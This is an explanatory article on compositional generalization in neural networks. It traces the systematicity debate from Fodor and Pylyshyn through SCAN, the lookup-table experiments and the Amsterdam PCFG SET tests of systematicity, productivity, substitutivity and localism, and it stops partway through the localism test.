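# Compositional generalization research and the GenBench taxonomy of generalization

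## What compositional generalization is and why it was disputed

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new inputs correctly by recombining parts and rules already learned. A person who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" will understand "brown cat" the first time they hear it, because they know the words and know that English puts adjectives before nouns. Linguists and philosophers have long treated this ability as central to human language. Cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether artificial neural networks can have it, which affects how far people can trust a network in situations its training data did not contain. In 2019, researchers at the University of Amsterdam turned the idea into five tests for neural networks. Some of those researchers later led GenBench, a multi-institution project that classifies generalization experiments along five axes.

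### The principle of compositionality

Compositional generalization takes its name from the principle of compositionality. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) quote the linguist Barbara Partee's 1995 wording of it in *Compositionality decomposed*, the paper that introduced the Amsterdam tests. The principle is that the meaning of a whole is "a function of the meanings of ..." and of the way syntax combines them. "Function" is meant in the mathematical sense, so the same parts combined in the same way always have the same meaning.

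The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), an entry last revised in November 2025, gives a formal version that goes back to the logician Richard Montague. Let m assign meanings to expressions, and let F be a rule of grammar that builds a larger expression out of smaller ones, e₁ to eₖ. The language is compositional if every such F has a partner G, an operation on meanings, for which

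m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ)).

In "Caesar conquered Gaul", F joins the name "Caesar" to the verb phrase "conquered Gaul". G takes the man Caesar and the set of people who conquered Gaul, and returns "true" if he is in the set.

The formula expresses local compositionality, under which a phrase's meaning depends only on its immediate parts and the rule that joins them. Arithmetic works this way. In 14 − (2 + 3), replacing (2 + 3) with 5 doesn't change the result, because only the value matters and not how it was produced. Under global compositionality, a phrase's meaning may also depend on the wider expression around it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave an example that seems to require this weaker version. Two logical truths X and Y hold in exactly the same circumstances, so on one common theory they mean the same thing. Yet Peter may think that X without thinking that Y, if he has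 never worked Y out. Hupkes and colleagues call the local view highly controversial for natural language, where context often determines what a word or phrase means.

An experimenter cannot test either version without first fixing the syntax and the theory of meaning. The words in the idiom "kick the bucket" contribute nothing about dying, but a grammarian who is free to decide what counts as a part can make the idiom compositional by entering the whole phrase in the dictionary as one word. The grammarian could treat every sentence of a language the same way. Theo Janssen proved in 1983 that, for any set of expressions that a computer program could list and any assignment of meanings to them, one can choose syntactic operations that make the assignment compositional. Wlodek Zadrozny reached a similar result in 1994 by changing the meanings instead of the syntax. As the Stanford Encyclopedia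 of Philosophy explains, one can replace any meaning function m with a new function μ such that μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)), where s.t is the string s followed by the string t. The old meanings remain recoverable because μ(s)(s) = m(s).

The principle describes languages, and Hupkes and colleagues point out that it also leaves open what would make a speaker or a model compositional. For example, a machine with an enormous table of sentences and their meanings could reproduce part of a compositional language without composing anything.

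### Systematicity and productivity

Experimenters therefore look for more specific abilities. In their tests, systematicity means understanding new combinations of parts that each appeared in training, but never together. For example, "brown cat" is new to a learner who has seen "brown" only with "dog" and "cat" only with "black". Productivity means handling inputs that are longer or more deeply nested than any in training. Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, illustrates this with the prefix "super-". Anyone who knows that it attaches to an adjective to make another adjective can go from "super-good" to "super-super-good" and so on.

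A language can keep gaining new expressions without consistent rules. Baroni cites a conjecture by the linguist Charles Hockett about an early stage of language in which speakers coined new expressions by blending unanalyzed wholes in inconsistent ways.

Not everyone accepts that people have these two properties. Nobody can prove that a natural language contains infinitely many sentences, and no speaker lives long enough to produce them. Systematicity is easier to check, but its limits are unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "within an hour" and "without a watch", which someone might understand without also understanding "within a watch". These limits matter when testing networks, because failing on a new combination counts against a network only if the combination makes sense. Hupkes and colleagues therefore require the combinations they hold back from training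 to be plausible given the rest of the data.

### The argument of 1988

Connectionism tries to explain the mind using networks of simple units. Each unit sums its weighted inputs and passes on a result, and the network learns by changing the weights. Connectionism was popular by the late 1980s. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked it in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, defending the older "classical" view that thinking consists of manipulating structured symbols.

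A simple example shows the difference they had in mind. A classical machine infers A from "A and B" by applying a rule that extracts the expression for A from the expression for "A and B", which literally contains it. A connectionist machine could make the same inference with a node labeled "A and B" that excites another node labeled "A", but the first node has no parts, even though its label does.

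Their argument starts from language. Any native English speaker who knows how to say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who had only memorized a phrase book could easily know one sentence and not the other, since a person can learn any page without the others. Knowing a language must therefore be different from having memorized a list of sentences.

Fodor and Pylyshyn then extended the observation from sentences to thoughts. If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, a person who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They suspected that the same holds for animals. It would be odd to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square. They admitted that this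 was an empirical question, but said they were prepared to bet that they were right.

The classical view explains this pattern by saying that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different positions, so a mind equipped for one is equipped for the other. On the connectionist view, as they described it, each thought has its own node and any collection of nodes is a possible mind. That view allows a "punctate" mind, able to think seventy-four unrelated thoughts and no others, and a mind that infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". Since such minds are not found, they concluded that the connectionist account of thinking is wrong.

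They anticipated the objection that an engineer could simply add the second node wherever the first exists, and they agreed that this was possible. But they argued that a theory of mind must also explain why nature produces only systematic minds, and the only mechanism they knew of that could explain this was structured symbols. A network that contained structured symbols would be a classical mind built out of neuron-like parts, which would make connectionism only a theory of how classical minds are implemented. Connectionists therefore had to choose between networks that lack the needed structure and networks that merely implement it.

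Fodor and Pylyshyn deliberately based their case on systematicity. An older argument relied on productivity, but leading connectionists denied that unbounded capacity was essential to human thought, and the argument from systematicity does not assume that capacity is unbounded. Their inference from systematicity to its cause is more vulnerable, because it is an inference to the best explanation and fails if a better explanation appears. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry names large language models as a possible source of a better explanation, since they handle new sentences fluently and researchers are still working out whether they process them compositionally.

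### The connectionist reply and Marcus's restatement

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist then at the University of Colorado, rejected both options. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) presents a way to represent constituent structure in a network's activity without giving any constituent its own unit. Smolensky writes that the work began as a response to the 1988 attack.

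The method treats a structure as a set of roles with fillers. Every role and every filler is a pattern of activity, that is, a list of numbers. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies each number in the filler's list by each number in the role's list, an operation called the tensor product and written ⊗. A filler (1, 2) and a role (3, 1) give the four products 3, 1, 6 and 2. To represent the whole structure, one adds the bindings together on the same units. Leaving the verb aside, the two sentences about John come out as

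- "John loves the girl": John ⊗ lover + girl ⊗ beloved
- "The girl loves John": girl ⊗ lover + John ⊗ beloved

The totals differ, although the parts are the same. According to Smolensky's earlier and shorter account in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, a simple operation recovers the filler of any role exactly if the role patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. As more roles are filled, the representation degrades gradually.

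The tensor product answers one of the 1988 objections. Fodor and Pylyshyn had criticized a scheme with separate, unanalyzable features for John-as-agent and John-as-patient, because it doesn't explain why a mind with one should have the other. In a tensor product, both representations are built from the same pattern for John. Smolensky also rejected the idea that networks should merely implement symbolic systems. He wrote that a network that only ran symbolic rules might be faster and survive more hardware faults, but would be just as brittle as the symbolic system. He wanted networks to process tensor product patterns by satisfying many soft constraints in parallel.

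The demand for a mechanism is harder to meet. Tensor products show that a network can represent structure when a theorist chooses the roles and fillers, but not that networks must be systematic. Other connectionists offered models, and *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge. Smolensky also conceded that the learning methods of the day seemed too weak for a network to discover linguistic representations by itself.

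A decade after the original attack, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued the case in terms of learning. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) starts from the observation that people easily apply a universal rule to items they have never met. Anyone told "if glork then frum", and then "glork", can infer "frum". To do the same, a network without symbols would have to generalize outside the space of its training examples, and Marcus argued that the kinds of network then popular could not learn to do this. An architecture that implemented operations on symbols might escape the limit. Experimenters can test this claim about networks by withholding some cases from training and seeing how the trained network handles them.

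### Training, testing and the choice of split

To train a network, researchers feed it example inputs, compare its outputs with the correct ones, and repeatedly adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. The correct output is the next word of a text for a language model, and a sentence in another language for a translation system. After training, researchers stop changing the weights and measure performance on examples they kept out of training. The rule for dividing the data into training and test sets is called the split.

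Researchers usually split a dataset at random, for example with 80% of the examples for training and 20% for testing. The test examples are then new, but the training data will normally contain similar ones. Baroni illustrates this with SCAN, a small artificial language of navigation commands. The command "look around left twice and jump right twice" may be absent from training, while both of its halves occur there, alone and in other combinations. A high score on a random split therefore shows that a network can handle new examples of a familiar kind, but gives little evidence about whether it has learned the rules that generated them.

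To test for compositional generalization, researchers need test data that are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning drawn from a different probability distribution than the training data. They can, for example, keep "brown" and "cat" in the training set but remove every sentence that contains both, or train on short sentences and test on long ones. These OOD tests are narrow because the words and rules stay the same and only the combinations or lengths change.

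Hupkes and colleagues observe that any model that gets a new sequence right must have learned some parts and some way of recombining them. They ask whether those are the parts and rules that underlie the data. This is hard to determine with natural text, because a model may fail when the text gave it too little reason to learn the rules, or succeed through memorization or a shortcut. Much of the early testing therefore used artificial languages, whose rules the experimenters had written.

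The networks in those experiments were mostly sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one string of symbols into another. An encoder processes the input and a decoder generates the output. Three families of them recur in this research:

- A recurrent model takes in the input one word at a time and updates an internal state that carries information forward from the earlier words.
- A convolutional model applies the same small filter to every short stretch of neighboring words, and stacks layers of such filters so that the upper layers cover longer stretches.
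- A transformer processes all positions in the input in parallel and uses attention, a learned weighting, to determine how much each position draws on every other.

None of the three has an explicit built-in grammar or tree structure for sentences, but Baroni warns against regarding such networks as blank slates. Attention, the division into encoder and decoder, and the gates that regulate the flow of information in recurrent models all build in strong assumptions, though rather different ones from those that linguists usually attribute to people.

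## The first tests on trained networks, 2016 to 2019

By the mid-2010s, recurrent networks were the best machine translation systems, even though nearly every sentence they translated was absent from their training data. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) took this as evidence of strong generalization, but noted that networks needed far more training data than people do, perhaps because the networks lacked compositional rules. Researchers could now test the 1988 claims directly with small artificial languages.

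Several of these experiments came from the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC) at the University of Amsterdam, where Willem Zuidema worked with Sara Veldhoen, then a master's student, and Dieuwke Hupkes. Zuidema and Rens Bod supervised Hupkes's doctoral thesis. Elia Bruni, Verna Dankers, Kris Korrel and Mathijs Mul joined later experiments. The other main group centered on Marco Baroni at Facebook AI Research and Brenden Lake at New York University, and the two groups sometimes published together.

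### Nested sums and diagnostic classifiers

Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016), in *Diagnostic Classifiers*, used a language of spelled-out arithmetic. Its words are the whole numbers from −10 to 10, "plus", "minus" and two brackets. The meaning of a sentence is its answer, so "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )" means 2. The brackets matter because grouping the numbers differently can change the result of a subtraction.

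A network that reads from left to right could solve such a sum in at least two ways. Take ( 5 − ( ( 2 − 3 ) + 7 ) ), at the moment when the network has just read the 3:

- Under the recursive strategy, it solves the innermost bracket first and now holds −1. It has stored the 5 and the unfinished subtraction for later.
- Under the cumulative strategy, it keeps a running total for the whole expression and now holds 6, because 5 − 2 is 3 and subtracting a −3 adds 3. It needs to remember which signs apply once a bracket closes, but no earlier numbers.

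Both strategies give −1. The longer version of the study, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, compared 20 simple recurrent networks with 20 gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have learned gates that control how much of the old internal state to keep. Each network had only 15 hidden units. The networks were trained on expressions with one, two, four, five or seven numbers and tested on expressions with up to nine.

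Most of the GRUs handled expression lengths missing from training, and their error grew slowly as expressions got longer. This is modest evidence of productivity, because nine numbers is only two more than the longest training examples. Three of the simple networks learned no structure, and it was unclear whether the other 17 had. The GRUs had much more trouble with right-branching expressions, such as ( a − ( b − ( c − d ) ) ), than with left-branching ones of the same depth, such as ( ( ( a − b ) − c ) − d ). The 2017 paper called the loss of accuracy with length mild, but two years later Hupkes and colleagues wrote in *Compositionality decomposed* that performance "quickly deteriorates".

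To find out which strategy the GRU followed, the researchers froze its weights and recorded its hidden state, the list of activations after each word. They worked out what number each strategy would hold at that point and trained a second, simple model, which they called a diagnostic classifier, to predict that number from the hidden state. The classifier was linear, meaning that it could only take a weighted sum of the activations, so that it would read out information already present and not do the arithmetic itself.

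The cumulative strategy fitted much better than the recursive one. Over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the correlation between predicted and expected values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. But the cumulative strategy fitted poorly on right-branching expressions, which should be easy for it because all their brackets close at the end, when there are no more numbers to add or subtract. The decoded values also changed smoothly from word to word, while the strategy's values jump and then stay constant. Hupkes and colleagues concluded from these mismatches that the network followed the cumulative strategy only roughly. *Under the Hood* (2018) applied the method to language models, to study how they keep track of whether a subject is singular or plural until they reach the verb.

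### SCAN

Lake and Baroni's SCAN dataset became the best-known of the early tests. It contains 20,910 navigation commands, built from 13 words, and a network must translate each into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of recurrent networks five times each and scored them by sequence accuracy, the share of test items whose entire output is correct. The table gives the best average score on each split.

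| Split | What the test contained | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 20% of all commands | 99.8% |
| Length | Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | Longer commands with "turn left", after training on that command only by itself | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | Longer commands with "jump", after training on that command only by itself | 1.2% |

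On random splits, the networks learned quickly. One trained on 4% of the commands got about 93% of the others right. On the length split, the networks succeeded mostly on the shortest test sequences. Some stopped too early. When the experimenters forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose to 60.2%.

The similar tests in the last two rows differ in how the networks had seen each action. They had seen LTURN in many contexts, because it also appears in the output for commands such as "walk left", but they had seen JUMP only alone. Even the success with "turn left" was odd, since one network correctly executed "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

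As Baroni acknowledged, a learner who has only met "jump" in isolation might reasonably conclude that it doesn't combine with other words. The network's internal representations also suggest that it never classed "jump" with the other verbs. On a similarity scale where 1 means pointing in the same direction, "run" and "look" scored 0.73, while "jump" scored only 0.15 with its nearest neighbor, "run". Training on longer commands containing "jump" helped, but the network needed more of them than a learner who had grasped the rule would. The best network got 38.3% of the remaining commands right after training on 8, and 88.4% after 32.

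Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, tested a network using only familiar words, so unfamiliar vocabulary could not explain its failures. When training included "around right" with every verb except "jump", the network correctly executed 98.43% of commands containing "jump around right". When training included "around left" and plain "right" but never "around right", accuracy on "around right" was 2.46%. The network could put a new verb into a familiar pattern, and training on the pattern with a single other verb was nearly enough, but it could not derive the pattern from the meanings of "around" and "right".

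High scores on SCAN are harder to interpret than low ones. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, pointed out that a network can do well by translating the command piece by piece, in order, without keeping track of what it has already produced. When they removed the connections that fed the decoder its previous output, one GRU's accuracy on the "turn left" test rose from 59.1% to 90.8%. They then reversed the task, so that the network had to produce the command from the actions, and the same change reduced accuracy on a random split from 99.8% to 51.2%.

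Bastings and colleagues also showed how much the failures depended on training details. By stopping training when performance on a separate validation set was best, they raised the top score on "jump" to 12.5%. Lake and Baroni had trained a translation network on the invented sentence "I am daxy", and it correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy". With the new procedure, a GRU translated 70.8% correctly from English to French. Networks still failed on most "jump" commands after this change, but the original translation result was much weaker evidence of a failure to generalize than it had seemed.

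Results also depended on architecture. Baroni reports that in 2019 a convolutional network reached 69.2% on "jump" and 56.7% on "around right". However, its errors followed no rule. For example, it could execute "jump left after walk" but not "jump left after run".

### Lookup tables and guided attention

In SCAN, a network must learn words, grammar and how to produce long outputs at once. Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, reduced the problem to applying one memorized function after another. Each function is a table that maps every three-digit binary string to another. If table g maps 001 to 110 and table c maps 110 to 111, then a network given "g, then c" and 001 must write 110 followed by 111.

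The researchers made eight tables, which give 64 ordered pairs, and trained 50,000 networks on the tables and on six of the eight possible inputs for each pair. On the two inputs left out, the networks averaged 19.6% accuracy. About 2% of them scored above 80%, and 0.75% scored above 90%. When the researchers trained a network's hidden units to follow a hand-designed procedure, it was correct in 96% of cases, which shows that suitable weights exist but ordinary training seldom found them.

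Which networks succeeded apparently depended on chance during training, such as the order of the examples, rather than on their random starting weights. Liška and colleagues trained 1,000 networks from one of the best sets of starting weights and 1,000 from one of the worst, and the results were about the same. Even the successful networks fell short of full composition. They seemed to treat each pair of tables as a single task with its own name, and they did not generalize well to pairs they had never seen. Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed that a network could be made systematic and asked why minds always are, a question this method leaves open because it succeeds in only about one run in a hundred.

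The Amsterdam group tried to make success reliable. Hupkes, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance*, told the network during training which input word to attend to at each step: first the binary string, then the first table, then the second. Let aᵢₜ be 1 if the network should attend to input word i while producing output t, and 0 otherwise, and let âᵢₜ be the attention it actually pays. For an output of T symbols, the method adds this penalty to the usual training error:

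L = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ aᵢₜ log âᵢₜ

The penalty is larger the further attention is from the target. Without guidance, no network averaged above 30% on the held-out data. With guidance, networks were nearly perfect on held-out inputs and did well on pairs of tables missing from training. They were slightly less reliable on pairs containing a table they had only seen alone, and their accuracy fell rapidly on sequences of more than two tables. When the experimenters also supplied the correct attention at test time, the networks almost always got even very long sequences right.

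Guided and unguided networks have the same architecture once training is over, so a missing component does not explain why the unguided ones failed. *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks* (Baan, Leible and colleagues, 2019) reports that the two kinds differed noticeably in how their weights and hidden activations were organized. But the guidance shows the network how to divide up the problem, which is most of what a compositional learner has to discover, and real tasks rarely come with such labels.

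Korrel, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Transcoding compositionally*, removed the need for the labels by changing the architecture. Their network passed the decoder one input word at a time and withheld the encoder's summary of the whole input. It scored 100% on held-out inputs, pairs and tables, while a standard network scored about 38%, 43% and 8%. They also added three exceptions to the rules to the training data. Their network first gave the regular answers for these and memorized the exceptions later, while the standard network showed no strong tendency to overgeneralize in this way. Korrel and colleagues proposed such overgeneralization as a measure of how strongly a network is biased toward rules.

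### Contrary evidence from logic

Mul and Zuidema (2019), in *Siamese recurrent networks learn first-order logic reasoning and exhibit zero-shot compositional generalization*, reported much better results for ordinary recurrent networks. Their networks read two sentences, such as "all Germans love all Romans" and "some Europeans like some Italians", and chose which of seven logical relations held between them, for example that the first implies the second. An automatic theorem prover supplied the correct answers. After training on fewer than 30,000 of about 40 million possible pairs, a GRU classified 96.0% of new pairs correctly, compared with 94.1% for the best network with the grammatical structure built in.

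Two further tests went beyond familiar kinds of sentence:

- **Length.** Sentences had five to nine words, depending on how often "not" occurred. After training on lengths 5, 7 and 8, the GRU scored 90.4% on lengths 6 and 9. After training on lengths 5 to 7, all the networks scored poorly on 8 and 9.
- **New words.** The GRU received ready-made numerical representations of words, derived from a large body of text, so it could process words absent from its training. Replacing "children" with "kids" lowered accuracy from 98.3% to 91.9%, but replacing "hate" with "detest" lowered it from 97.4% to 48.2%. With all five nouns in one set replaced by similar ones, the GRU still scored 86.7%. With animals, religions or American places instead, it scored between 56% and 59%.

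Mul and Zuidema argued that a network that only memorized examples and interpolated between them could not have done this. The tests with similar nouns support this argument. The scores on new topics support it less than they may appear to, because although random guessing among seven answers would yield about 14%, a model that ignored word order scored 51.3% on the ordinary test. The length results suggest that the GRU could handle lengths that fell in a gap in its training data or one word beyond it, but needed training examples close to the new lengths.

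### Why the results did not settle the question

In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes and colleagues observed that these studies had convinced neither side, partly because researchers meant different things by "compositional". Some tested whether a model could apply symbolic rules productively, others whether it could process hierarchical structure, and others whether it could divide its input into reusable parts. A network could pass one of these tests and fail another without contradiction. For instance, the arithmetic language tested deep nesting with familiar words, while SCAN's "jump" split tested whether a network could use one unfamiliar verb in commands with little nesting.

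The tests were also scored differently. In arithmetic, a network's error was the squared distance from the right answer, so a close answer scored well. In SCAN, one wrong action made the whole output wrong. The logic networks only had to choose one of seven labels.

Researchers also disagreed about how much success was enough. Lake and Baroni's best network scored 90.3% on "turn left", but they judged from the pattern of errors in a similar network that their best one had reached this score in a "very counter-intuitive way". Mul and Zuidema counted their GRU's score of 90.4% on new lengths as evidence of compositional generalization. Both networks showed some composition if that means doing far better on new combinations than memorization would allow, but neither did if it means applying a rule without exception.

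## The Amsterdam five-part test of compositionality, 2019 to 2020

Dieuwke Hupkes, Verna Dankers, Mathijs Mul and Elia Bruni responded to this disagreement by splitting compositionality into five properties and testing the same three kinds of network for each. *The compositionality of neural networks* (2019) reported the first scores. A revised version, *Compositionality decomposed*, appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2020 with some scores changed. The transformer's productivity score, for instance, fell from 0.56 to 0.50. The scores below come from the revised version, except for one breakdown from 2019.

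Earlier experiments had tested systematicity and productivity, but the other three properties were less familiar in this research. They concern how a network treats synonyms (substitutivity), whether it works out an expression from its smallest parts upward (localism), and what it does with exceptions to a rule (overgeneralization). Hupkes and colleagues described each test in general terms so that others could apply it to any task that turns one sequence into another. They wanted to find out which aspects of compositionality a network has, not to prescribe which ones it should have.

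### The PCFG SET language

The tests needed a language without idioms or other irregularities. In PCFG SET, the language the group built, each input consists of strings of symbols and instructions for editing them, and the correct output is the edited string. PCFG stands for probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for building sentences in which each rule has a probability. Three rules determine the structure of an input S:

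- S → U S: an operation with one argument, followed by an expression.
- S → B S , S: an operation with two arguments, followed by two expressions with a comma between them.
- S → X: a plain string of symbols, such as "A B C".

An S can contain another S, so expressions can nest to any depth. U stands for any of the first six operations in this table, and B for any of the last four.

| Operation | Effect | Example |
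|---|---|---|
| copy | Leaves the string as it is | copy A B C D → A B C D |
| reverse | Reverses the order | reverse A B C D → D C B A |
| shift | Moves the first symbol to the end | shift A B C D → B C D A |
| swap | Exchanges the first and last symbols | swap A B C D → D B C A |
| repeat | Writes the string twice | repeat A B C D → A B C D A B C D |
| echo | Writes the last symbol again | echo A B C D → A B C D D |
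| append | Puts the second string after the first | append A B , C D → A B C D |
| prepend | Puts the second string before the first | prepend A B , C D → C D A B |
| remove_first | Deletes the first string | remove_first A B , C D → C D |
| remove_second | Deletes the second string | remove_second A B , C D → A B |

A more typical input is "append swap F G H , repeat I J". The language has no brackets, but each operation takes a fixed number of arguments, so the words can only group in one way. The answer comes from working outward from the innermost operations:

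1. swap F G H → H G F
2. repeat I J → I J I J
3. append H G F , I J I J → H G F I J I J

Hupkes and colleagues generated about 100,000 different input-output pairs and used 85% for training, 5% for validation and 10% for testing. To discourage memorization, they used an alphabet of 520 symbols and never gave the same string to an operation twice. They also limited these strings to five symbols, which later affected the localism test.

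PCFG SET inputs resemble English sentences in length and depth. The researchers parsed the English half of a large collection of translations and recorded each sentence's length and the depth of its grammatical tree. They generated a large random sample of PCFG SET inputs, selected a subset with a similar mix of lengths and depths, and estimated the probabilities of the grammar's rules from that subset. As a result, long inputs are relatively rare in the training data.

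### The networks and the two measures

The group trained one network from each of the three main families. The recurrent network had attention and two layers of long short-term memory units (LSTMs), which have gates like those of GRUs. The convolutional network had 15 layers, and the transformer had six layers in its encoder and six in its decoder. The researchers took the sizes and training settings from earlier work, mostly on machine translation. They ran every experiment three times per network, changing only the random seed, and averaged the results.

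Three of the five tests use sequence accuracy. For substitutivity and localism, Hupkes and colleagues used a consistency score, which is the share of input pairs that should get the same output and do, whether or not that output is correct. Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x, and let x′ be a changed version of x with the same meaning. For N such pairs,

consistency = (1/N) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) = f(x′ᵢ)],

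where the bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match completely and 0 if they differ anywhere. This separates two questions that accuracy mixes together. A network may know some rules only imperfectly and still apply what it knows in the same way every time.

The table gives the average scores that Hupkes and colleagues reported.

| Test | Measure | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
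| Ordinary test set | Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Systematicity | Accuracy | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Productivity | Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Substitutivity, both synonyms in the same contexts | Consistency | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Substitutivity, one synonym only in simple inputs | Consistency | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Localism | Consistency | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Overgeneralization | Highest share of exceptions treated by the rule | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

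The three runs of each network usually gave similar results. The standard deviation was at most 0.03, except on overgeneralization, where it reached 0.07.

On the ordinary test set, all three networks were nearly perfect on inputs with a single operation. They made more mistakes as inputs became longer, more deeply nested or richer in operations. To compare the operations, the researchers put different ones in front of the same complex inputs. "Repeat" was hard for every network, probably because its output is twice as long. "Reverse" was also hard for the recurrent and convolutional networks, but for the transformer it was no harder than "echo", "swap" or "shift". Hupkes and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, since only the transformer does not have to encode neighboring symbols in order.

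### Systematicity and productivity

For the systematicity test, the researchers removed four combinations of adjacent operations from the training data: "swap repeat", "append remove_second", "repeat remove_second" and "append swap". This left 82,000 training examples. Each of the 10,000 test examples contained at least one of the missing combinations.

The training data still contained every operation, and sometimes both operations of a missing pair appeared in the same input. For example, when the missing pair was "repeat remove_second", the training data could include "repeat reverse remove_second A B , C D" but not "reverse repeat remove_second A B , C D", where the two operations are adjacent.

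Accuracy was lower than on the ordinary test set, falling from 0.92 to 0.72 for the transformer, from 0.85 to 0.56 for the convolutional network and from 0.79 to 0.53 for the recurrent one. This surprised the researchers, because they had designed PCFG SET so that a high ordinary score would require systematic recombination. A network could evidently score well without learning to combine the operations freely. Accuracy also varied widely between pairs in the 2019 breakdown, where the transformer scored 0.80 on both pairs with "remove_second" but only 0.53 on "swap repeat". With only four pairs, the average depends heavily on which ones the experimenters withheld.

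The test was also relatively undemanding. In 1994, Robert Hadley distinguished levels of systematicity by how far a new sentence departs from the training data. A learner with weak systematicity can handle new combinations if each word is in a position where it appeared in training. A learner with strong systematicity can also handle words in positions where they never appeared in training, which Hadley considered closest to what people do. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues write in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) that the PCFG SET test appears to require only weak systematicity, since most operations probably occurred during training in most of the positions they have in the test. If so, the low scores count more heavily against the networks, and even a high score would not show humanlike systematicity.

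To test productivity, Hupkes and colleagues trained the networks on inputs with up to eight operations and tested them on inputs with nine or more. The transformer got half of these right, and the other two networks got fewer than a third. But long inputs are harder even for a network trained on long examples, because they give more chances for error and are more likely to contain a difficult operation. The researchers therefore compared these results with the networks' scores on inputs of the same length after ordinary training, which includes some long examples. At almost every length, the networks did worse without long training examples, so the difficulty of long inputs does not fully explain the low scores.

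The researchers also checked whether the networks ended their outputs too early, as some did on long SCAN commands. They counted how often an output was only a piece of the correct answer. Early stopping did occur, but it was not the main cause of failure.

The drop in accuracy gives a somewhat different picture from the final scores. Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, defines a "compositionality factor" for comparing a model's accuracy on a familiar dataset A with its accuracy on a dataset B of new combinations:

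CFACT(A, B) = max(0, acc(A) − acc(B))

A lower value means that the model loses less on new combinations. With the ordinary test set as A, the PCFG SET scores give these values:

| Test used as B | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Productivity | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

By this measure, the transformer's lead over the recurrent network on productivity shrinks from 0.20 to 0.07, because the transformer started from a higher score. The comparison is rough, since Duneau's measure is for one trained model and Hupkes and colleagues retrained the networks for each test. Still, much of the transformer's advantage seems to come from doing the task better in general.

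### Substitutivity

If two words mean the same thing, exchanging them should not change the meaning of the expression that contains them. The philosopher Peter Geach gave an example from natural language that complicates this principle. "Plato was bald" means the same as "baldness was an attribute of Plato", but replacing the first with the second turns "The philosopher whose most eminent pupil was Plato was bald" into nonsense. Hupkes and colleagues set such cases aside and examined when a network treats two individual words as synonyms.

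They chose four operations, two with one argument and two with two, and gave each a synonym, which was a new word with exactly the same effect. They then trained networks under two conditions:

- **Equal distribution.** The researchers replaced half of the occurrences of each operation with its synonym, chosen at random. A network could therefore recognize the synonyms by the company they kept as well as by their effects.
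- **Primitive contexts.** The synonym occurred only in inputs where it was the sole operation, while the original word also occurred in complex ones. The network had to infer from a few simple examples that the two words did the same thing.

The researchers exchanged the synonyms in an input and compared the two outputs. Under equal distribution, the transformer and the convolutional network were almost fully consistent, scoring 0.98 and 0.95. The recurrent network scored only 0.80, although nothing in the data distinguished the two words. Its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, help to explain this. The embeddings of the synonyms were far apart, though not as far apart as those of unrelated operations, whereas in the other networks they were close together.

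The condition with primitive contexts resembles SCAN's "jump" test, except that the networks also saw an exact synonym of the rare word in complex inputs. Here the convolutional network fell to 0.58 and the recurrent one to 0.60, but the transformer still reached 0.90.

A network can get a high consistency score either by recognizing that two words are synonyms or by learning each word correctly on its own. Hupkes and colleagues distinguished these cases by looking at mistakes, since a network that makes the same mistake with both words cannot merely have learned both meanings correctly. Among pairs with at least one wrong output, the two outputs matched in 34% of cases for the transformer, 14% for the recurrent network and 9% for the convolutional one. They concluded that none of the networks truly treated the words as synonyms. Most of the transformer's consistency score of 0.90 came from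 pairs where both outputs were right, which is good evidence that it could learn a new word from few examples but weaker evidence that it had connected the word with its synonym.

### Localism and fused operations

PCFG SET is locally compositional, like arithmetic, and the localism test checks whether a network treats it that way. The researchers had each network solve an expression one operation at a time, always starting with the innermost one, and inserted the network's own answer into the next input. They called this unrolling. For "echo append C , prepend B , A", a network that makes no mistakes goes through three steps:

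1. Given "prepend B , A", it outputs A B.
2. Given "append C , A B", it outputs C A B.
3. Given "echo C A B", it outputs C A B B.

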